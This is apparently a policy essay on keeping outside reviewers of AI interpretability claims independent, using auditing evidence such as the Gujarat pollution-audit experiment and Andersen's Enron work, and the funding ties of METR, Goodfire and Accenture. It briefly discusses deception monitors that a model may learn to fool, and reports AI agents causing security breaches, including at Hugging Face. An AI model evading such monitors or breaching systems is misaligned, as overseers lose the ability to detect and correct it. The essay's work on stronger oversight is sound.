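Evidence from accounting supports the reputation argument. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) examined whether local offices of audit firms are more lenient with clients that are large relative to the office. Among companies in possible financial distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive. In a broader sample, larger clients also had smaller accruals, the accounting entries that leave managers the most room to adjust profits. Both results suggest auditors are more careful with large clients, probably because a large client's failure would damage the auditors more.

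This evidence applies only partly to interpretability. When a company goes bankrupt a year after a clean audit, everyone can see it, and investors can sue. This is much less likely when a reviewer accepts a weak claim about a feature. The monitor may miss deceptive behaviour that nobody else notices either, and even after an incident the reviewer can say that explaining 70 per cent of the behaviour seemed reasonable. The 5 per cent chance of exposure in the example may therefore be too high.

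Reputation also belongs to the firm, but one person often makes the judgment. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, less than 1 per cent of its worldwide revenue, and collapsed two years later after Enron's failure. Concern for its reputation should have kept the firm from taking the risk, but Enron mattered far more to Andersen's Houston office and to the partner who ran the account than to the firm as a whole. A reviewing organisation should therefore make sure that the lead reviewer's pay and promotion don't depend on keeping the developer happy.

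Publishing the fee won't show whether a reviewer is earning a surplus. *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* (2018) discusses accounting research on audit fees that are higher than a statistical model predicts. Earlier work by Doogar and colleagues found that these premiums persist when a client changes auditor, which suggests that they mostly reflect how much work the client requires. A premium could also reflect an auditor's skill and resources. An interpretability review may be expensive simply because the team retrained the dictionary five times. Readers learn more from the fee if the report also lists the hours and computing time it paid for.

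### What happened when polluters stopped paying their auditors

The best evidence that payment arrangements change findings comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times, measures pollutants and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

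Everyone involved told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Some reports sold for less than it cost to collect the samples, which suggests that some auditors weren't collecting them. This happened under rules that look respectable. Audit teams have to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years, an audit firm can't serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports.

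Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative at 473 plants over two years. They picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things there:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000.
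- Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeats received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, with 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. When the colleges measured the same group of plants, 59 per cent were over the limit and only 19 per cent fell in that band. About 29 per cent of the auditors' readings across all pollutants falsely showed that a plant complied.

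The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the result doesn't come from better auditors joining the scheme. Plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Some cheating continued, since auditors still placed 39 per cent of particle readings in the suspicious band, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat measurements.

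The experiment can't show which change produced the results, because every plant in the new system got the random assignment, the flat fee from the pool and the repeat measurements together. Accuracy pay began only in the second year. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that it helped by itself, but they did not randomise it separately.

They also give reasons to think that each part depends on the others. If auditors are paid more but nobody repeats their measurements, a plant can still bribe them. Repeat measurements do little if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency continues to bring in business. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of honest work. Anyone who copies only the central pool therefore shouldn't expect the 80 per cent.

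The money in the pool also came from the researchers, who had raised it for the study. The plants didn't pay into it, so the experiment can't show how companies behave when they have to finance a pool themselves.

The lesson about who chooses and pays the reviewer applies fairly well to interpretability, since a developer that picks its reviewer and controls renewal is in much the same position as a Gujarati factory. The accuracy bonus is harder to copy, because two competent teams can disagree about a deception feature if they used different seeds or control behaviours, whereas they should get similar readings from a chimney with the same instruments. A bonus for matching the second team might reward reviewers for guessing what their colleagues will say.

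Whoever commissions a review for a flat fee should work out what a proper one would cost, including retrained dictionaries and new test cases, before discussing price with any reviewer. Otherwise the lowest bid will probably come from a team that plans to accept the developer's own dictionary rather than retrain it.

### Bias without any intention to mislead

The reviewer DeAngelo describes knows the finding is bad and weighs whether to hide it, but a reviewer of interpretability work may more often come to believe the convenient answer.

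In Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), participants read the same information about a company for sale, and some played an auditor working for the buyer or the seller. Those playing auditors gave a public valuation, which could favour their client, and then a private estimate, which the researchers rewarded for accuracy. The private estimates still favoured the client. Since the participants no longer had a reason to exaggerate, they had apparently come to believe their biased figures. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes a similar exercise in which the sellers' auditors gave private estimates about 30 per cent higher than the buyers' auditors did.

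The participants played a role for about an hour, whereas professional reviewers have training and colleagues to correct them. But being on one side was enough to bias the participants, even though they had no contract to renew and no friends at the company.

In Gujarat, by contrast, new incentives made auditors much more truthful. The results probably differ because the tasks do. An auditor who writes down a reading without taking a sample knows that the number is false, and can stop when there is no longer an incentive to cheat. Somebody valuing a company has to weigh ambiguous facts, and paying them for accuracy doesn't help them see which way their judgment is biased. Deciding whether a necessity score of 0.25 supports the claim "this feature detects deception" seems much more like valuing a company.

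Medical research has a similar problem on a larger scale. Lundh and colleagues (2017), in the Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, found that manufacturer-funded drug and device studies reached favourable conclusions about 34 per cent more often than other studies. The usual checks of a trial's methods didn't explain the gap. Some of it may arise because companies fund trials of products they already expect to work. Still, the finding suggests that careful methods may not remove a funder's influence.

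Changing who pays the reviewer will not remove this kind of bias if the reviewer still feels that it is working for the developer. The contract can help by naming another client, such as a fund, a regulator or a group of the developer's customers. The reviewer then reports to that client and can side with it instead of the developer.

### Shopping for the kindest reviewer

A developer can also get a flattering result from reviewers who are completely honest, by asking several of them and publishing the best answer.

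Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled this for credit ratings in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*. In their model, each rating agency gives an unbiased estimate of how good an investment is. The company selling the investment sees several ratings and shows buyers only the most favourable. For simple investments the agencies nearly agree, so choosing among them gains the seller little. As investments become more complex, the estimates spread out and the most favourable one moves further from the truth. More competition between agencies increases this bias because the seller has more estimates to choose from. The result depends on buyers not fully allowing for the ratings they never saw.

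Suppose a circuit really explains 60 per cent of a behaviour and three honest reviewers each estimate the figure. If their errors are normally distributed, the highest of the three estimates will average about 62 per cent with a standard deviation of 2 points, and about 73 per cent with a standard deviation of 15. With five reviewers and the larger standard deviation, the average would be about 77 per cent. Nobody has measured how far competent interpretability reviewers disagree, but 15 points seems plausible, because dictionaries change from seed to seed and there are no accepted cut-offs.

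Evidence from real ratings suggests that money adds to the problem. Strobl and Xia, whose work Duflo and colleagues cite, compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, one agency paid by companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was larger where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the business-oriented ratings team did.

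New York's attorney general tried to reduce this conflict in 2008 through an agreement that required upfront payment for ratings. Under a similar rule for interpretability reviews, the developer would pay in full before hearing any results. The developer should also announce each review when it signs the contract, so that readers notice if one never appears. Preliminary conversations need care too, because a developer can shop for a favourable reviewer without commissioning anything by informally asking five reviewers what they think of 70 per cent.

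### Fees from the developer

Anthropic's contract with Accenture is the clearest current example of a developer paying its own evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic doesn't describe its investment as a fee, and it presumably covers more than payments to Accenture.

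Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company is paying Accenture directly. Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither source exists yet.

The two companies also have other business together. According to Stanciuc, Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that Accenture would have a business group devoted to Claude, with training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. A damaging report on Claude could therefore cost Accenture more than a review contract, because it would have to sell clients a product that its own staff had criticised.

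Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole is unlikely to depend on Anthropic's money, but Faculty, whose staff are doing the evaluating, might. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's yearly revenue of around $70 billion, though it could be a large share of Faculty's income.

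The international accountants' code has numerical limits for this kind of dependence. They are stricter for companies in which the public has a large interest, such as listed companies and banks:

- If such a client provides more than 15 per cent of an audit firm's total fees for two years running, the firm must tell the client's board and consider having an outside accountant review the second audit before it issues its opinion.
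- If this continues for five years, the firm must normally stop auditing that client.
- For other clients, the threshold is 30 per cent for five years in a row, after which the firm has to consider an outside review.

Under the code, firms should also consider whether a single office or partner depends too heavily on one client. The code bars close business relationships with audit clients unless the relationship is insignificant and any financial interest in it is immaterial. If this rule applied to AI evaluation, Accenture's Claude business would have trouble meeting it.

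A strict 15 per cent limit on income from any one developer would be hard for specialist interpretability reviewers to meet. A specialist firm with six equal clients gets almost 17 per cent of its income from each, so it would need at least seven, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to pay for reviews. The limit would push the work towards big consulting firms, which can easily stay under 15 per cent but tend to have other business with the same developers. A better rule for a small field would count all income from the developer, apply the limit to the unit doing the review, and let a specialist briefly exceed it if someone outside the firm checks the report before publication. Specialists can also supplement their client income with donations or public money.

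Until better funding exists, some reviews will go ahead with the developer's money or not at all. The contract can remove a good part of the incentive in DeAngelo's model:

- Fix the fee and the computing budget before anyone sees a result.
- Have the developer pay the full amount to a third party, which releases it when the reviewer delivers a report, whatever the report concludes.
- Forbid talks about renewal or other work until the report is public.
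- Publish the fee together with everything else the two organisations buy from each other.

None of this helps much if the developer is free to choose a gentler reviewer next time.

### Free access, tokens and computing time

METR accepts free tokens but no cash from the developers it reviews. Anthropic also gave METR's team company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

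This arrangement removes the yearly fee from DeAngelo's sum and is a real improvement on a paid contract, but the reviewer may still have something to lose. METR uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. The tokens it uses to test the developer's model are part of the access a review requires, but those it uses for other research are closer to a donation. If the developer withdrew them after a harsh report, METR would have to buy tokens or do less research.

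A reviewer could keep one free account for the review and pay the normal price for all other use. It could also state how much the free use would have cost. If a developer gives $300,000 worth of computing to a reviewer whose yearly budget is $1 million, readers should know that, even though no money changed hands.

Who pays the reviewer matters even more for interpretability work because it uses so much computing. A reviewer who wants to retrain a large dictionary from five seeds may need to run the job on the developer's machines. A developer that controls the budget could allow one run and say its chips are too busy for the other four, without ever refusing them in writing. The parties should agree on an amount of computing at the start and reserve some of it for tests the reviewer thinks of later.

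Donated computing also leaves the developer free to end the arrangement. Gyges raises this objection, among others, about METR, whose authority at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it to.

### Donations, and donors who own shares

A reviewer that takes no fees needs other funding, and in AI safety this comes mostly from philanthropy. The sums have grown quickly. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the Audacious Project, a funding initiative, raised about $38 million for a joint project between METR and the research organisation RAND, of which METR was to receive about $17 million. By 14 August 2026, METR's *Updates* page reported commitments of around $71 million from the previous six months.

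Financial security of this kind protects independence. In the invented example, concern for its reputation would deter the reviewer from a cover-up only if exposure would cost it more than $12 million. An organisation with $71 million in commitments could lose that much if about a sixth of its donors' money went elsewhere. Donors who give because they want a strict reviewer can punish leniency in a way a paying client never would.

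Donors are a problem when they have an interest in the developer. METR's rule against taking money from employees of frontier AI companies is useful, especially because many of them hold valuable shares. But the rule, as worded on METR's *Why donate?* page, doesn't cover investors or former employees who kept their stock.

Some of METR's donors come close to that gap. METR lists Schmidt Sciences, co-founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, among its supporters. Schmidt took part in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. METR also names individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has also invested in Anthropic. The firm's investment doesn't establish what those individuals own, and Schmidt may since have sold or given away his shares. A reviewer could ask its larger donors about such holdings and publish the answers. METR's list also includes pooled funds, and for those the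 reviewer would need to ask the manager whose money it is.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, raises the same question. Its main funder has long been Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz invested in the same 2021 Anthropic round as Schmidt. Coefficient funds several organisations that assess AI companies or their models. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient.

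Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. That reply has some merit, because a donor who has given the shares away no longer gets richer when their price rises. But if the charity keeps the shares, its grant budget still rises and falls with the developer's value. Stan reports that the next wave of money for AI safety, $40 billion a year by the article's estimate, depends on two AI companies listing their shares. Many nonprofit reviewers could then have a financial interest in high share prices for the companies they review, even if no donor ever comments on their findings.

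How much this matters depends on whether the donor can influence the review. Suppose a charity holds $500 million of a developer's shares and funds half of a reviewer's budget. A report that cut the share price by 1 per cent would cost the charity $5 million. The charity could punish the reviewer at the next renewal, as a client can in DeAngelo's model, though its staff may care far more about safety than about 1 per cent of one holding. The best protections are long grants, a board on which the donor has no seat, and several donors whose wealth comes from different sources. Reviewers could also extend the accountants' 15 per cent limit to donors with large stakes in the developer.

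Epoch AI's *Funders* page is a good model for disclosure. The research group lists the date and amount of every donation of $70,000 or more, and the purpose of many of them. For example, the page shows that Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million in general support in October 2026 and $2.74 million for a data centre tracker in March. An interpretability reviewer could also state whether each donor holds shares in a developer under review.

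### An industry levy

Under a pooled levy, every large developer pays into one fund, and the fund pays the reviewers. A reviewer that criticises a developer gets its next assignment from the fund, so the developer has no contract to cancel.

If payment into the pool is voluntary, an annoyed developer can leave and take a sixth of the budget with it, so members should at least commit for several years. If developers sit on the committee that selects reviewers, they can favour lenient ones. A pool removes each developer's individual power over its reviewer, but developers as a group may still prefer a field in which explaining 60 per cent of a behaviour counts as success.

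Existing schemes show parts of the design. In 2002 the United States created a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors of public companies. Those companies have to help pay for the oversight, but each still pays its own auditor. In AI, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced a safety fund of more than $10 million in 2023 with money from four developers and several philanthropists. The fund was for research grants, and it would not go far if it had to cover regular reviews of every large model.

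A levy can also come with conditions. Drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. A developer about to release a model would have reason to ask an interpretability fund for target dates too. Deadlines aren't always bad, but a reviewer with ten days left is more likely to accept the feature dictionary it was given.

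### Government money and insurance

A government can pay for reviews through taxes or a mandatory levy, which solves the problem of developers leaving. Britain's AI Security Institute already helps fund METR, so some public money reaches outside reviewers.

Public funding also puts pressure on reviewers. A government that uses a developer's models in its offices, or hopes the developer will build a data centre in a poor region, may not welcome a report that the monitoring is weak. Budgets also change after elections. The money would be safer if it were held by an agency that isn't responsible for promoting the AI industry and committed for several years at a time.

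Public involvement isn't enough. In Gujarat, a court ordered the audits and a state agency received every report, but its staff barely looked at them because the agency thought the readings were worthless. Officials need to act on an interpretability review, for example by asking for a better monitor before a model goes into a sensitive government system, or developers will soon stop caring about its findings.

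Insurers are the only possible payers that lose money directly if a reviewer is too lenient. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $500 million of damage caused by its model, and a good review would lower the yearly chance of a claim for the full amount from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The review would save the insurer an average of $2.5 million a year, so the insurer should be willing to pay up to that much for it each year. The insurer gains nothing from a flattering report, unless a strict review would drive the developer to a competitor.

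An insurer pays only up to the policy limit. If the limit is $500 million, an accident that causes $50 billion of damage costs the insurer no more than one that causes $500 million, so it will spend too little on preventing the worst accidents, which may be the ones a deception monitor is for. Insurers also need a history of claims to set prices, and nobody knows how often a wrong interpretation of a feature leads to a loss that a policy would cover.

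Insurers may also have personal ties to reviewers. Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board, co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. His experience is an advantage in a new line of insurance, but an insurer that hired METR would need to list the connection on its register.

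## Keep reviewers from judging their own tools and advice

A reviewer that takes no money from the developer can still have a stake in the result if the developer's claim depends on something the reviewer made. This is self-review, one of the five threats in the accountants' code. It happens easily in interpretability because the people who can check a deception feature often also build the tools for finding one.

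Reviewers will probably be asked to judge their own tools and advice more often. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from long-term research towards investigating misbehaviour and building monitors that read a model's activations. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their written reasoning may catch less misbehaviour. A developer that needs a monitor quickly may ask outside experts for advice, and later ask the same experts whether the monitor works.

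### How self-review happens

A reviewer may have written the code that trained the developer's dictionary, or advised on the monitor. It may sell the platform on which the developer found the feature, so a negative finding would hurt its sales. Its staff may have co-authored the paper that introduced the method, so their scientific reputations depend partly on the method working.

A reviewer willing to admit a mistake may still fail to notice it. Suppose the dictionary code cuts off every transcript after 1,000 words. Lies told later in a conversation never reach the dictionary, so it has no feature for them. A reviewer using the same code will cut off its test transcripts at the same point and find nothing wrong.

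If the developer's test and the reviewer's test each miss a flaw with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss it is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

With $p$ at 20 per cent, two unrelated tests both miss the flaw 4 per cent of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 12 per cent of the time. If both sides use the same tool in the same way, the correlation is 1 and both miss it 20 per cent of the time, so the review adds nothing. Nobody has measured this correlation for interpretability tools, but two teams that share a dictionary will presumably share many of its errors.

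A reviewer can bring its own tool to a model for the first time without reviewing its own work, and this is a good way to avoid the developer's blind spots. The conflict arises when the developer has already used that tool to produce the claim under review.

### Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen is the best-known case of an auditor doing too much non-audit work for a client. In 2000 it earned $52 million from Enron, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, told Congress that part of the $27 million paid for work auditors normally do, such as tax work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit in the 1990s, so it was checking the company's books as both internal and external auditor.

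Enron's board set up a committee under William Powers, a law school dean, to investigate. The committee's February 2002 report focused on Enron's deals with partnerships run by its finance chief or controlled by other insiders. Some of these deals, known as the Raptors, appeared to protect Enron against falls in the value of its investments, but the protection was backed largely by Enron's own shares. The Raptors kept almost $1 billion of losses out of Enron's reported results in little more than a year.

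Andersen had charged about $1.3 million to help structure the Raptors and advise on how to account for them. It charged $5.7 million for advice on all the partnership deals, on top of its regular audit fees. It then audited the accounts that included those deals. The Powers committee concluded that Andersen had failed to meet its professional responsibilities and had not brought its concerns to the board.

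Carl Bass belonged to a group at Andersen that audit teams consulted on difficult accounting questions. He disagreed with parts of the Raptor accounting, but the Houston team went ahead. In March 2001, Andersen took him off Enron matters after Enron complained. A US Senate subcommittee later criticised Enron's board for letting Andersen do internal audit and consulting work while also serving as the company's outside auditor.

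The $27 million in fees for other services doesn't by itself show why Andersen's audits of Enron failed. Many large American companies then paid their auditors more for other services than for the audit, and most of them didn't collapse. The $25 million audit fee gave Andersen a reason to keep Enron happy even without any consulting. Enron's managers also withheld information about some of the deals. Eisenberg and Macey's *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (2004) compared the big audit firms and found that Andersen's clients did not have to correct their accounts significantly more often than other firms' clients. Andersen's criminal conviction doesn't settle the question either, because it concerned the destruction of documents, and the Supreme Court overturned it in 2005.

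The $5.7 million is much smaller than the $27 million but more revealing, because Andersen's auditors could not have rejected the Raptor accounting without rejecting their own firm's advice. An interpretability reviewer that had helped a developer choose the threshold for its monitor would be in the same position, even if the help was unpaid and took only two afternoons.

### Bans and caps on other services

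The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 201 bars audit firms from selling eight kinds of service to the public companies they audit, and most of them have a rough equivalent in interpretability:

| Banned for audit clients | Nearest equivalent for an interpretability reviewer |
|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and preparing financial statements | Training the dictionary or labelling its features |
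| Designing or installing financial information systems | Building the monitor or the platform that calculates the scores |
| Appraisals, valuations and fairness opinions | Supplying the figure for how much of a behaviour a circuit explains |
| Actuarial services | Estimating how often the monitor will fail |
| Outsourced internal audit | Running the developer's own checks on its features |
| Management functions and human resources | Deciding what happens after an alarm, or choosing the developer's interpretability staff |
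| Broker, investment adviser or investment banking services | No close equivalent |
| Legal services and expert services unrelated to the audit | Defending the monitor for the developer before a court or legislature |

The auditors' oversight board can add to the list. Other services, including most tax work, need advance approval from the client's audit committee, a group of directors independent of management.

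The rules that put section 201 into effect contain a useful exception. An audit firm may still do bookkeeping, systems, valuation, actuarial or internal audit work if it can reasonably conclude that the results won't be subject to its own audit. A similar exception for interpretability would let a reviewer build a tool for a developer's image model and still review claims about the developer's language model, as long as the language team doesn't use the tool.

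The European Union has its own list of banned services for auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. It also limits what they can earn from the services that remain legal. Once an auditor has sold such services to a client for three years in a row, the fees for them in the next year can't exceed 70 per cent of the average audit fee over those three years:

$$N_t \le 0.7 \times \frac{A_{t-1}+A_{t-2}+A_{t-3}}{3}$$

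Here $N_t$ is this year's fees for permitted other services and each $A$ is a past year's audit fee. If Enron had paid $25 million for its audit every year, the cap would have been $17.5 million. Andersen's $27 million would have been well over that, though the EU might have counted some items differently.

Such a cap would limit a large firm like Accenture, which does much more business with Anthropic than evaluation work. It would do little to prevent self-review, because it measures only money. A nonprofit that gave away its dictionary code would meet the cap because it charged nothing, but it could still be judging its own code.

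The EU rules are better on timing. They bar a firm from auditing a client if it designed the client's financial controls or information systems during the audited year or the year before. One year suits accounts, which start again annually, but interpretability tools stay in use for as long as they are convenient. A reviewer's ban should therefore last until the developer stops relying on the reviewer's work.

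### Does other work make audits worse?

Researchers have looked for harm from non-audit fees for decades, and the results are mixed.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, found warning signs at companies that bought more of these services. They were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts, and they had larger discretionary accruals, the kind managers can most easily adjust. But Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) showed in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* that these results depended heavily on the method. When they adjusted the accruals for each company's performance, they found no systematic evidence that auditors had become more lenient.

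Researchers can also test auditors' independence by checking whether they warn that a struggling client might not survive, since clients dislike these warnings. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between non-audit fees and an auditor's willingness to issue such a warning. They suggested that fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighs the extra income.

*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) is the study closest to self-review. It looked at companies that later had to correct their accounts. If auditors overlook faults in their own work, corrections should be more common where the auditor also designed the financial systems or ran the internal audit. The researchers found no consistent link for either service, though they found some link between corrections and unspecified services. Companies that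 bought more tax services from their auditor had fewer corrections, perhaps because the tax work taught the auditor more about the business. But few companies bought systems or internal audit work from their auditor, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect of those services.

The hope of future sales may influence auditors more than current fees do, as DeAngelo's model would predict. In *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality* (2014), Causholli, Chambers and Payne found signs of weaker audits where clients bought more nonaudit services the following year. The pattern appeared before Sarbanes-Oxley but not after it.

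Overall, the evidence doesn't justify assuming that auditors who do other work for a client are biased. The case for the bans depends at least as much on auditors appearing independent. Schmidt (2012) found that after a company corrected its accounts, plaintiffs were more likely to sue the auditor if the company had paid it high non-audit fees.

The null results are only mildly reassuring for interpretability. They are mostly based on fees, which don't show whether an auditor had to judge its own work. Unlike interpretability reviewers, financial auditors also face detailed standards and the risk of ruinous lawsuits. The result on tax services probably does apply to interpretability, since a reviewer that has worked with a developer's models will know where to look.

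### Goodfire at OpenAI

Goodfire is the clearest current example of a company that both builds interpretability tools and assesses a developer. It has published a lot about its business, and other details come from press reports.

According to OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, Goodfire monitors and debugs training runs with its own platform, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The researchers will use the findings to improve safety, so Goodfire is an adviser as well as an assessor. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, so "assessor" can cover both jobs.

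The platform is also a product. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* advertises Silico as a system that can run a "health check" on a model, debug it and reshape its behaviour. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced a funding round in February 2026, says the platform's purposes include training pipelines and monitors for deployed models. It also reports that training guided by interpretability halved one language model's hallucinations.

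If a feature supplies the training signal, the model may learn to change the feature without changing the behaviour. Reviewers who later used the company's own tool would then see an improvement, and they could find the failure only with a different detector or a direct test of the behaviour.

Goodfire isn't yet reviewing its own work at OpenAI, because its main task there is not to accept or reject a published claim. It would be reviewing its own work if OpenAI announced that a training run had produced no deceptive features and cited Goodfire, which had helped debug that run, as the independent check.

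Anthropic's investment is also well documented. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Anthropic among the investors and quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in support. According to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Goodfire had earlier received seed money from a fund that Menlo and Anthropic lead together. Anthropic isn't among the named investors in the February 2026 round, which raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, but it may have kept its earlier stake. Bak-Coleman points out that the public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If a remaining stake were Anthropic's only tie to Goodfire, AEF-1 would require only disclosure.

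Goodfire's staff have older ties to the field's main methods and companies. Menlo's 2025 post lists Lee Sharkey and Nick Cammarata among the staff. Sharkey was an early developer of sparse autoencoders for language models and co-founded Apollo Research, now another of OpenAI's assessors. Cammarata started OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. If a review depended on whether sparse autoencoders find real features, Sharkey would be unusually well qualified to answer, but he would also be judging a method he helped establish.

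The evidence for the acquisition talks comes from press reports. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times this summer while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* says the talks were about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Mowshowitz relays that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable without a deal.

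If the reports are right, the price was at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. A possible sale is like a job offer to the whole company, so readers would want to know whether the talks are over. Turning down that much money suggests that Goodfire's owners care about something besides a quick sale. None of these ties is evidence that Goodfire has slanted a finding for or against OpenAI.

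A reviewer may also have strong public views, as Cammarata does. In October 2026 he published a 26,000-word post arguing that researchers have misread the apparent tangle inside neural networks. His main example was a neuron in an old image-recognition model that responds to both cars and cats. He concluded that it was detecting a V shape they share. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. Excluding everyone with an opinion would rule out most of the experts, so it makes more sense to put a sceptic such as Potts on the same review.

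### Why use a toolmaker at all?

Few people can do this work. Menlo calls Goodfire's team the best for the problem, but as an investor in Goodfire it would be expected to. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models with their training data and code, provides better evidence. It describes how Goodfire traced a model's unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, then tested fixes that kept the model's other improvements. Outsiders can check work on an open model like this, unlike work done at OpenAI.

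Barring all toolmakers from reviewing would leave many reviews to independent people who have never trained a large dictionary. Goodfire may also do more good as an adviser than as a reviewer, since OpenAI can fix a fault found during training before anyone uses the model. Mowshowitz compared the arrangement to contract work but was still glad that OpenAI was getting the help.

Selling a tool doesn't in itself disqualify a reviewer. In its OpenAI pilot, Transluce may use some of its own tools on OpenAI's models. It also offers Docent, a product for analysing how AI agents behave. Using Docent to look for problems that OpenAI's tests missed would be an ordinary outside check. But if OpenAI had produced the test results with Docent, Transluce would be checking its own product.

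### A rule for joint work

The test for each claim is whether a negative finding would expose a fault in something the reviewer made or recommended. If it wouldn't, disclosure is enough. If the reviewer made something general that the developer then applied without the reviewer's help, a second reviewer should check that part. A reviewer that worked on the claim itself should not review it.

| Joint work | Decision |
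|---|---|
| The reviewer brings a tool that the developer did not use for the claim | Harmless; disclose |
| The two worked together on a different model, and the claim uses nothing from that work | Harmless; disclose |
| The reviewer gave a public talk or published general guidance on monitors | Harmless; disclose |
| The developer used the reviewer's free public code without its help | Second reviewer |
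| The reviewer's staff co-authored the method, but not its use on this model | Second reviewer |
| The developer produced the claim on a platform it buys from the reviewer | Disqualified |
| The reviewer trained the dictionary, or chose or labelled the feature | Disqualified |
| The reviewer designed the monitor or advised on its threshold, paid or unpaid | Disqualified |
| The reviewer's features helped to train the model, and the claim is about the trained behaviour | Disqualified |

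The second reviewer needs its own code and test cases, and its verdict on that part should be final. A different team at the same organisation isn't enough. Bass was in a separate group from Andersen's Enron auditors in Houston, but they could still overrule him.

A conflict disqualifies a reviewer from checking the affected claim, not everything the developer publishes. Under this rule, Goodfire could keep debugging OpenAI's training runs but couldn't independently review claims about those runs. It could still review another developer's deception feature if that developer had found it without Goodfire's tools. If that developer were Anthropic, Goodfire would first have to disclose what stake Anthropic holds in it.

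## Set rules for hiring from and by the developer

The rule on joint work would cover a reviewer who trained the developer's dictionary as an outside adviser, but not one who trained it as an employee of the developer and joined the reviewing organisation last month.

A waiting period helps when a reviewer used to work for the developer and may have to judge their own work or that of old colleagues, or may still own shares. It helps less when a reviewer hopes to work there, and so has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who do the hiring. It doesn't help when a reviewer has learned the subject from the developer's papers and researchers and shares their assumptions, which can happen even to someone who has never wanted a job there.

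### A small field, close to the developers

Interpretability is exposed to these hiring risks because it has few specialists. Reviewers can better judge a claim about a deception feature in a large model if they have trained a large dictionary or traced circuits in such a model, and the most experienced people mostly gained that experience at a developer.

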